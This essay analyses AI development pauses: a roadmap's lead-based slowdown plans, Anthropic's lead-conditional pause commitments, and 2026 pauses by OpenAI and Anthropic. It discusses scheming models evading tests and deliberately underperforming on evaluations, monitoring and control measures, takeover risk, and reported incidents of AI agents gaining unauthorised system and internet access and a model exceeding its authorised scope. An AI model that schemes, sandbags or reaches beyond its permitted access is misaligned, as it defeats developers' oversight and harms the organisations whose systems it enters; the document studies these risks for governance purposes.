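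The lead matters again if there is no such agreement. The alignment roadmap that comes with AI 2040, a rough draft by Greenblatt and a co-author, covers this case as Plan C. It assumes a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors. The company's leaders are willing to slow down for several months to reduce takeover risk, but they lean towards continuing and would accept a large risk to improve their chances of winning.

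AI 2040 and Greenblatt's 2025 post both label their plans with letters, but the letters don't mean quite the same things. Greenblatt's Plan A describes a level of political will, while AI 2040's Plan A is a particular agreement with detailed rules about chips and research. His Plan C gives a company a lead of two to nine months. AI 2040's Plan C covers leads of 1 to 12 months, and it also applies if the US government regulates its own companies as strictly as it can without losing to China. Greenblatt puts a lead secured by the government under Plan B. AI 2040 also includes a Plan S, a much longer shutdown of AI development, which has no equivalent in his list.

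The roadmap says the most likely outcome of Plan C is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, and it recommends the plan only for a company that can't get more time. It also predicts that real companies will do something much less reasonable.

### When the slowdown starts

A company following the roadmap's Plan C keeps improving its models until they would be capable enough for a handoff if they were also trustworthy. At that level, AI systems could do all AI research and continue the safety research. The company then stops raising their general capability and uses most of its lead to make the handoff safe. It keeps some months in reserve because the AI systems that take over will need time to align their own successors before a competitor overtakes them.

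The reason for waiting seems to be that more capable models can do more safety research per month, and studying them reveals more about the systems that matter. A company that used up its lead on today's models would have to rely on people for much of the research, and might learn things that didn't apply later. Redwood Research similarly advises its imaginary developer, Magma, to scale up aggressively until AI makes its software research more than about three times faster, and to spend most of its safety resources on preparation in the meantime. After that, Magma might continue with automated safety work, join a long coordinated pause, or give up its ability to compete.

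Waiting makes sense only if the models built in the meantime stay under control. The roadmap relies on monitoring and restrictions that should prevent a catastrophe even if a model is scheming (pretending to cooperate while working against its developers). If these measures stop working before the models are capable enough for a handoff, the company may have to pause earlier. The authors would still accept some risk of losing control of the earlier models if doing so left more time for the handoff.

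During the pause, the company would try to find out whether its models are scheming. It couldn't rely on ordinary tests, because a scheming model would try to pass them. Researchers would instead study models that they had caught scheming, or had deliberately trained to behave like schemers, and see which countermeasures worked. They would also build tests of whether models do good work on questions whose answers are hard to check, such as whether a safety argument is sound. They would train models on some of these tests and hold others back to see whether good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar problems.

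A company would put some of its effort, and part of its short lead, into trying to get more time. For example, AI systems could help design ways to verify an international agreement, or produce demonstrations that convince governments of the danger. If this succeeded, the company might move from Plan C to a plan with years available.

The company has reason to extend the pause if the researchers find evidence of scheming, and to end it if a rival is catching up fast. Both can easily happen at once, and then the company has to choose between handing over to models it distrusts and letting someone else go first.

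### What changes with a larger lead

With a larger lead, the company could pause before its models reached the handoff level and still have months left once they reached it. It would then not need to trust its control measures as much. The roadmap describes this as unlikely in Plan C, where the lead is at most a year.

A lead of several years would make other approaches possible, such as whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. People could then work at the speed of AI without having to trust AI. One of the roadmap's authors guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of enormous investment once fairly powerful AI systems were available to help. He considers it almost hopeless in Plan C. If he is right, extending a lead from six months to nine would not make emulation usable, but extending it to five years might.

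If a company has poor security and China's progress comes mostly from leaked models and algorithms, slowing down early uses up almost none of its lead, because China slows down too. The roadmap suggests that American companies in this position might go only as fast as China would by default, which would give them the most time before a handoff. However, the same leaks put dangerous models in more hands.

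A company with almost no lead has worse options. It could stop trying to control its models early, hope that they aren't scheming, and save its remaining effort for the handoff. Or it could let itself be overtaken, put all its resources into safety research, and offer the results to whoever is ahead. The authors think the company's leaders would strongly resist this second option, and that a competitor might not use the research properly.

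In the roadmap's Plan D, the safety team can't stop the company from training more capable models, so the team may have to do its most important work later, on models more capable than it would have chosen.

### How much research fits into six months

All three plans assume that extra months reduce risk, and Plan C depends heavily on late months being worth more than early ones. The roadmap includes estimates that allow a rough test. It expects that as AI increases the speed of research labour in AI development from 3 times the human rate to 15 times, safety research will go about three times faster on average. One of the underlying estimates takes the speedup of safety research to be the speedup of AI research raised to the power of 0.6. At a speedup of 3 this gives

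3^0.6 ≈ 1.9,

and at a speedup of 15 it gives about 5.1. Safety research gains less because much of it is harder to check, which makes it harder to train AI systems to do it well.

If a company spends six months on safety research when AI triples the speed of AI research, it gets as much done as people alone would in about 12 months. For the handoff level, one of the authors gives an 80% range of 5 to 100 for the speedup of AI research. Under the same rule, safety research would speed up by a factor of 2.6 to 15.8, so six months would be worth 16 to 95 months of human work. These estimates are probably too high, since the authors expect safety research to fall slightly further behind at higher speeds.

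The calculation also assumes that AI can speed up every part of the work. Now suppose that a quarter of it has to proceed at human speed. If AI makes the rest k times faster, the overall speedup is

1 / (0.25 + 0.75/k),

which can never exceed four.

| When the company spends its six months | Human-equivalent months if all the work speeds up | Human-equivalent months if a quarter stays at human speed |
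|---|---|---|
| AI research is 3 times faster | 12 | 9 |
| Handoff level, AI research 5 times faster | 16 | 11 |
| Handoff level, AI research 100 times faster | 95 | 20 |

The quarter is an invented figure, but it makes a large difference. In the most favourable case, waiting makes six months eight times as valuable if AI can speed up all the work, but only about twice as valuable if people remain a bottleneck. In the least favourable case, waiting adds a third or less either way. The argument for a late pause therefore depends on how much of the work can be handed to AI, and on whether the gain justifies the risk of building more capable models first.

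Some of the work will probably stay slow. The roadmap predicts that at the handoff level, people's ability to follow and check the research will limit progress. Smarter models wouldn't help much, because the company would have to hold them back until its staff understood the models' work. Experiments also need computing power, and adding AI researchers doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Research on philosophy or strategy may have no quick test, and AI systems can be good at producing arguments that merely sound right.

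The recommended scenario seems to assume that the slow part of alignment research is learning when to trust the results. Astral Codex Ten describes billions of AI systems putting tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. If labour were the only limit, they would hardly need a pause of several years.

AI labour could also be worth much less than these figures suggest. *What's the short timeline plan?* requires that the first AI to speed up alignment research significantly isn't successfully scheming. If it is, the company might spend its whole lead on work that falsely reassures it. The roadmap treats this as one of the main dangers, second only to a model secretly corrupting its successors. It proposes controlling the models well enough to catch sabotage and continuing to study examples of scheming. That may work, but checking for sabotage is a task people would be reluctant to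 leave to the models they suspect.

It is also unclear whether a few months would be enough even if everything went well. In a comment on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI developers need to do for safety, one researcher proposes aiming for more than three years between the first AI systems that people could trust to take over the work and the point when competition forces anyone to build substantially superhuman ones. Even the longest lead in the roadmap's Plan C is a third of that, and the company has to spend most of it before the handoff, whereas the three years would start only once the AI systems could be trusted.

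### Whether more time is always better

Even ten years may seem too few. The AI Futures Project takes Plan S seriously, and in the discussion of its announcement one of the scenario's authors said that it might even be better than Plan A. Readers there argued over what people would do with the additional decades. One wanted to use them to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether and how to build superintelligence. The author replied that raising the whole population's intelligence would be almost impossible within 30 years, and that a smaller group of enhanced people might race to superintelligence even faster. He mentioned other ways the world could become better prepared, including better public reasoning and tools for monitoring AI development without exposing private information.

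Their disagreement seems to come partly from different views of how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks AI systems can do most of the research under supervision will expect the returns to diminish rapidly after a few years of such work. Anyone who believes the problem is not yet understood will want decades, and will put little value on being able to run more AI systems in the meantime.

Delay also has drawbacks that grow with time. Astral Codex Ten says the greatest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement behind Plan A collapses and the race resumes. The scenario allows for one side to hide about 1.5% of its chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that these would take somewhat more than a decade to produce a dangerous advantage. Better chips and algorithms would make a secret project easier, and the world would go longer without AI's help against other threats, such as pandemics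 and nuclear war. Waiting therefore seems worth much less after a decade or two, and could eventually make things worse.

A company in Plan C faces the same trade-off within months, because its rivals keep getting closer. A seventh month of safety work may still be useful, but if it lets a reckless competitor build superintelligence first, the world may be worse off than if the pause had ended after six.

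### Stopping in time

A lead is useful only if the company recognises when to use it. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* raises this problem about Google's safety plan, which introduces stricter measures once models become sufficiently capable. The plan can work only if somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous and if tests reveal a model's dangerous abilities. The roadmap's Plan C depends on a similar measurement, because its pause starts when models reach a certain level of capability rather than on a set date.

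Errors matter more when AI is improving faster. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every three months, a company that notices the threshold two months late will have models that can complete tasks about 60% longer than it intended. A scheming model could cause a longer delay by deliberately doing badly on the tests. The best response is probably to stop early and leave room for error, but this uses up lead, and a company with a two-month lead can't leave much room.

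The roadmap shares some of this pessimism. It predicts that companies will pass the important thresholds without stopping because they are too eager to increase capability. It also predicts that companies will avoid a deliberate handoff out of a misplaced wish to keep people involved, and that AI systems will then take over in practice as the work becomes too fast for anyone to follow. The roadmap argues that even a risky handoff would be better than this if the company had measured its models' abilities and chosen the moment.

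A company might also recognise the moment and carry on. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* points out that Google's plan relies on the company giving enough of its computing power to alignment research later, when that power would also be very useful for getting ahead. The roadmap avoids much of this problem by assuming a responsible leader. Without that assumption, a longer lead might just mean that the company reaches superintelligence first by a wider margin.

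One reply is that clear evidence could change people's minds. Under the roadmap, a company that caught its models trying to escape or to corrupt their successors would inform the public and use the evidence to push for an international agreement. But the authors think governments may remain unconvinced even then, and they prepare for a world in which developers repeatedly catch their models misbehaving and keep deploying them. Another reply is to commit to a pause in advance, as Anthropic did, before anyone knows how large the lead will be or how much the company would lose by giving it up.

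## Anthropic's pause commitment and its condition of a significant lead

Anthropic made its pause commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The original commitment did not depend on the size of the company's lead. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised that if it is ahead of its rivals, it will slow down, but only while it believes its lead is significant.

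### The original promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, restates the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk below an acceptable level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the policy defined capability levels and the protections each one required. If Anthropic couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

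If the commitment did not depend on the size of the lead, a company with a one-month lead would have to pause for as long as one with a year's lead. If the missing protections took six months to build and its closest rival kept developing its models, the company with the one-month lead would finish the pause five months behind.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues that the promise was never quite this firm. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. On his account, the old promise also depended on rivals, but Anthropic would have had to rewrite the policy to get out of it.

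### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, rewrote the pause commitment and justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

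The new policy therefore separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations.

A lone pause does not obviously make the world less safe. In Gan's model, where all the labs are equally careful, restraint by one lab makes a catastrophe less likely. A lone pause does harm on balance only if the company that pauses is more careful than its rivals or would lose influence over them by falling behind.

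*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices because they compete with it for staff and customers. Amodei says that this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for a company that is behind. His evidence is his experience of recruiting. If a trailing company does keep some influence, Anthropic would lose only part of its influence by pausing, and the case against pausing unilaterally depends on how large that part is.

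### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and seems to have still been in force in mid-November, since Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found that the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was a risk report from August. Another revision may be coming. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was considering changes to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

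The promises about delay are in Appendix A, which describes three scenarios.

The scenario "Anthropic in the lead" applies when Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This could take a long time, because for models at this level Anthropic recommends security that would hold against groups backed by leading states, controls that bind every employee, including the chief executive, and good evidence that the models have no dangerous goals. But the duty to delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

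The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then reduce risk at least as much as those competitors do, as far as it can tell, and must delay until it can do so.

"General upleveling" applies when a competitor has introduced a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

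Anthropic needs stronger evidence to start a pause as the leader than to end one. It needs clear evidence about what its rivals will soon build before it starts, but it can end the pause once it no longer believes its lead is significant. An ambiguous report about a rival's progress could therefore prevent a pause or end one.

The policy doesn't put a number on "significant" or "soon", even though the numbers matter. If Anthropic stops completely while its rivals continue at full speed, and each month of pause shortens its lead by a month, the longest delay the clause can require is the initial lead minus the smallest lead that counts as significant.

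| Lead when the pause starts | Longest delay if 1 month is significant | If 3 months | If 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | None |
| 8 months | 7 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 11 months | 9 months | 6 months |

If the safety work takes six months, a company with an eight-month lead would finish it under the loosest of these definitions. Under the other two, it would stop before finishing unless it chose to continue. Carlsmith's limit on burning a lead allows a developer to use up the whole lead. Appendix A requires less, because the duty ends while Anthropic is still ahead.

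The pause could be even shorter. A model counts as highly capable largely because of its effect on the speed of AI research. If a rival's rate of progress also doubled during the pause, the rival would close an eight-month gap in four months.

### Deciding that a model is highly capable

A highly capable model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Two years' worth of progress would be a factor of 81, because the second year's gains multiply the first's.

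The comparison is with both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic has changed this definition more than once. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 excludes cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. For example, if the pace of progress would have halved without AI, and AI brought it back to its old rate, the threshold would not be met, even though AI had doubled the pace of research. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The company says it wants the threshold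 to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, and admits that this has been hard to turn into a test. Each change affects when the promises in Appendix A can take effect.

In an amended prospectus filed on 10 November 2026, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A document dated a day earlier and published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

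Measurements had already shown Anthropic to be close to the threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

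It is unclear whether the announcement satisfies the first condition of the leading-company scenario. Appendix A requires a highly capable model that exists or is imminent, but according to Zinner, the prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give a date. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. If such a model is imminent, whether the company must pause alone depends entirely on what it believes about its rivals.

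### Three companies two months apart

Suppose companies A, B and C have all adopted Appendix A. Company A will have a highly capable model in January, company B in February and company C in March. Each would need six months of work to show that catastrophic risk is contained.

In January, A knows that B is a month behind, so it can't have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. B and C can't claim the lead either, because A's model already exists. The promise to pause as the leader therefore applies to none of them. The promise to match competitors that have strong safety measures doesn't apply either, because no competitor has them. All three continue with their models without breaking their promises. If all three had stopped for six months, they could have finished the safety work and resumed in the same order.

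Now suppose that some of them already have strong safeguards, and that the others know it. The promise to match competitors gives these results:

| Companies with strong safeguards | Who has to delay |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | Nobody, unless one reduces risk less than the others |
| A and B | C, until it matches them |
| A only | Nobody |
| None | Nobody |

When only A has strong safeguards, neither B nor C has to delay, because the other is also unsafe. The clause can force a careless company to stop only if no other company is careless. It would work well if most of the industry were already safe, but it has no effect in the situation that worries Anthropic most, where several developers are racing without strong protections.

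A competitor that keeps its safeguards secret affects the condition in the same way as one that has none, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor. This need for evidence is one reason Anthropic is interested in what it calls legible demonstrations of safety, which other developers can check. The condition is also harder to meet when more competitors are near the frontier.

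The companies could break the deadlock if each promised instead to pause for as long as the other two did, whatever the state of their safeguards. Appendix A covers whether competitors are already safe, but not whether they would be willing to stop. Such a promise could hold under some conditions in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but not in Gan's. Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge the safety of every frontier developer, ideally through regulation harmonised across countries.

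OpenAI's 2018 Charter covers the case where OpenAI is behind. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. As an example of when this might apply, the Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. If companies B and C had made and kept this promise, company A would no longer have only a one-month lead, and it would have time to finish its safety work. But B and C would first have to agree that A was ahead and deserved their help. A company that thought itself more careful could decline, and the Charter leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

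### When no promise to delay applies

Appendix A therefore doesn't cover the case in which Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one relevant rival lacks strong safeguards or can't show that it has them. Anthropic may still pause then. Since version 3.1, published in April 2026, the appendix has said that its commitments don't rule out caution in other circumstances, and that the company "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic described the changes in that version as mostly clarifications. It has used this kind of freedom at least once, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

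Anthropic has other obligations that do not depend on a lead, so they remain even when it has no duty to delay. Once its AI research is automated to the level of the threshold, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious research on security, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside researchers do. These obligations take staff and computing power, but they are easier to meet than a commitment to pause because Anthropic can keep building models while it meets them.

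The policy also sets rules for how Anthropic may cite its competitors as a reason to continue. A marginal risk argument holds that a company's models add relatively little danger given the other AI systems that already exist. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the industry as a whole is high and relies partly on this argument, it must compare its models and protections with those of its competitors in its risk report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

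In the three-company example, A, B and C might all make the marginal risk argument in the same month. Each could correctly say that if it stopped alone, two dangerous projects would keep running and the total risk would stay high. The reporting rules would put each company's reasoning on record, which might help a government see that it needed to step in, but they would not slow any of the companies down.

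Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also promises that Anthropic, which believes AI can be built safely, would stop if it ever came to think otherwise, regardless of its lead over rivals. This sets a much higher bar for pausing than the original RSP, under which missing protections were reason enough to pause, even if Anthropic was confident of developing them later.

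### The broken promise and the judge of the lead

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, counts the new policy among the actions that make him doubt Anthropic's intentions. In his list, reproduced by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he describes version 3 as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. This is accurate for the general promise. The main exception is Anthropic's duty to delay when it is the leader, which is still unilateral but ends if it loses the lead.

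Karnofsky's reply that the policy always allowed revisions is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but a weaker one to people who trusted the company more because of the promise or took it as a model for others. GovAI notes that such company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The timing also counts against Anthropic to some extent, because it gave up the general promise while saying that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen.

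One argument for making the change early is that if a company expects to abandon a promise under pressure, admitting it beforehand lets rivals and governments plan around what it will really do. If Anthropic had kept the old wording and dropped it during a crisis, others might have relied on a pause that never came. The drawback is that the conditional promise puts less pressure on Anthropic than the old one did to have its protections ready in time.

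A more serious weakness is that Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold: whether its model is highly capable, whether the evidence about its rivals is clear, and whether its lead is still significant. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi raises a similar doubt about Amodei's promise to stop, and sees no explanation of why Anthropic would recognise that it could no longer build AI safely and then act on it. Anthropic's own filings partly support this worry. According to Zinner, the company told investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration in its development only afterwards.

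Anthropic also has a financial interest in whether its lead counts as significant. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi takes Anthropic to be claiming in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A clear lead could oblige it to stop that work, which gives it a reason to describe the lead as unclear. It has the opposite incentive with customers and investors, who like to hear that a company is ahead. Outsiders would have good reason to object if Anthropic claimed a long lead in its marketing and an insignificant one in a risk report.

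Anthropic must have an external reviewer examine any risk report that covers highly capable models and leaves out information important for judging the risk. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version and publishes an assessment. The assessment can expose a poor argument about Anthropic's own models, but a reviewer who sees only Anthropic's documents can't tell what other companies will have in two months. Evaluators working inside several companies could compare them better. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit such evaluators, although thezvi reports that neither has given them the same access as an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property from each other.

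## The pauses of 2026 as a test of whether restraint follows the lead

Anthropic has a duty to pause on its own only while it has a significant lead. If every developer behaved that way, there should have been very few pauses in 2026, because the leading companies were close together. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that the top American developers are often only a few months apart. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, the two main rivals at the frontier, both stopped or delayed parts of their work more than once.

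This is evidence against the claim that developers pause only when they are comfortably ahead. It is much weaker evidence against the milder claim that a short lead keeps pauses short, and most of what happened fits that milder claim.

### What the companies stopped

Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents, during training or testing, gained access to computer systems or networks without permission.

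In August OpenAI announced that it had halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety framework calls Critical.

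OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. The run was still on hold on 18 August, while researchers trained and tested models at a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, after the company had put new safety and security requirements in place, and that some smaller experiments were still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

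Anthropic's summer pauses were narrower. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own, after the incidents it reported on 30 July. For several weeks it also suspended its higher-risk RL environments (sets of tasks and scoring rules used to train models). By the end of August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training.

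The same post reports that in April, months before those incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its main RL environments for about a month because it was building them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and kept those out of training until they were fixed.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, 23 days after restarting its largest run, because a research model had gained limited internet access. This pause was broader, covering both RL training and the company's internal use of its frontier models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI had AI agents look for ways out of its research environments, and they found flaws the company hadn't known about. The August pause had evidently ended before those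 environments were secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

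No incident prompted the most recent delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, but Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models.

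### How close the rivals were

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been close together when the summer pauses began. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that in July the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, third in the world, behind one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model. The ranking doesn't measure how many months apart the two companies were, but it gives no sign that either had a comfortable lead.

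OpenAI also appears to have paused without any public assurance that its main rival would do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, reports Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic did not disclose until 31 August that it had suspended some of its own training environments.

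Unreleased models make the comparison less certain. During its August pause, OpenAI already had Astra, which it found much better at discovering and exploiting software flaws than GPT-5.6 Sol, its model in the July ranking. Within a week of releasing Astra in early September, OpenAI revealed that it had an even more powerful model, Axios reported. Managers who knew about these models may have believed they were well ahead of Anthropic, which had unreleased models of its own. A company decides whether to pause based on what it privately believes about its lead, and public rankings are a poor guide to those beliefs.

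No rival clearly gained from the pauses. By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen from third place to ninth as American companies released new models. China gained ground on another measure. Lianhe Zaobao's *美国AI企业对中国同业领先优势大幅收窄 降至新低* cites a Bloomberg analysis in which the best Chinese model trailed its American rivals on a benchmark by 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 3% by early October. The gap narrowed by six percentage points before the summer and by another six over a similar period that included the pauses, so there is no sign that the pauses made it narrow faster.

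However, the effects could take longer to appear. If a company postpones a training run in August, the resulting model may be late or weaker the following winter, and outsiders won't know what it would otherwise have released. Anthropic may have benefited when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, since Anthropic announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, but it would probably have released them anyway. Anthropic's own delay is too recent for anyone to have visibly taken advantage of it.

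### How much of a lead the pauses used

The pauses were short even compared with a lead of a few months. The table shows how much of a lead each pause would use up if rivals continued at full speed and every day of pause shortened the lead by a day. A three-month lead is roughly the gap between leading American companies, and Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months.

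| Pause or delay | Length | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| OpenAI's August halt of some RL training | 2 weeks | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 6 weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| Aschenbrenner's example of a safety delay | 6 months | 200% | 100% | 50% |

The real shares for 2026 are probably smaller, because other work continued. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the August halt covered only some aspects of training. A company with a one-month lead could have taken either of OpenAI's pauses without losing that lead, so they provide little evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for the six months that some plans require.

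The pauses did have drawbacks. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and this use continues after training resumes.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is stronger evidence. It could use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and it would put a company level with its closest rival six weeks behind. Amodei described it as one of several voluntary steps, and nothing suggests that Anthropic took it because its policy required a pause. But the company had released new models three weeks earlier and could keep selling them.

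Companies also have reasons to pause that don't depend on their lead. A developer whose agents break into other organisations' systems may face lawsuits and lose customers, and it has to repair its security eventually. A model that learns to cheat in faulty training environments is less useful, so Anthropic's April freeze may have improved its products as well as their safety. A short pause to fix such a problem can make commercial sense even for a company that is behind.

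Politics may have played a part in the November delay. Amodei announced it in an essay calling for legislation, and 樊 (*Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月*, 2026) notes that it came as the Democrats regained control of Congress. Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but thinks that at other times circumstances compel it to act in ways that aren't obvious.

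Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances its capabilities can help develop more powerful ones. For legislation covering all frontier developers, Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition limits restraint, although a first trial would probably be short in any case. It is what one would expect if Amodei thought a company could wait much longer under a common rule than alone.

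### The public argument about pace

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July letter, was mainly a request to government. According to IFP, an American think tank, the signatories wanted the United States to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed the letter. The company later distinguished pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination that outsiders can verify. All of the year's pauses were examples of pacing within a company.

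In September Amodei called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, though not to halt training. He wrote that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have done so. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. This suggests another explanation for the timing of the pauses. Developers may have begun to hold back in 2026 because their models had become more dangerous and more worth studying, regardless of how their leads had changed.

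Amodei's proposal would slow AI development while protecting existing leads. If companies in democratic countries slowed down together, none would lose its commercial position to another. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wants governments to help arrange this, with limited exemptions from antitrust law for cooperation on safety. He also suggests checkpoints where a model that reached a certain capability level could advance only with evidence of specific safety properties. To keep China from catching up in the meantime, he favours limits on its access to advanced chips and stronger measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express.

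Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never specifies which capabilities a country needs to lead in, by how much, or for how long. Without some answer, it is hard to work out how much the United States can slow down and still keep its lead.

Other executives supported the proposal at first. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he agreed about the need to pace the frontier. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. By early October, however, Altman had told Politico that he disagreed with Amodei and that their companies had very different philosophies of regulation. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Altman thinks AI's benefits justify some risk, and that he considers it unacceptable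 for a single lab to monopolise the technology and decide for everyone else.

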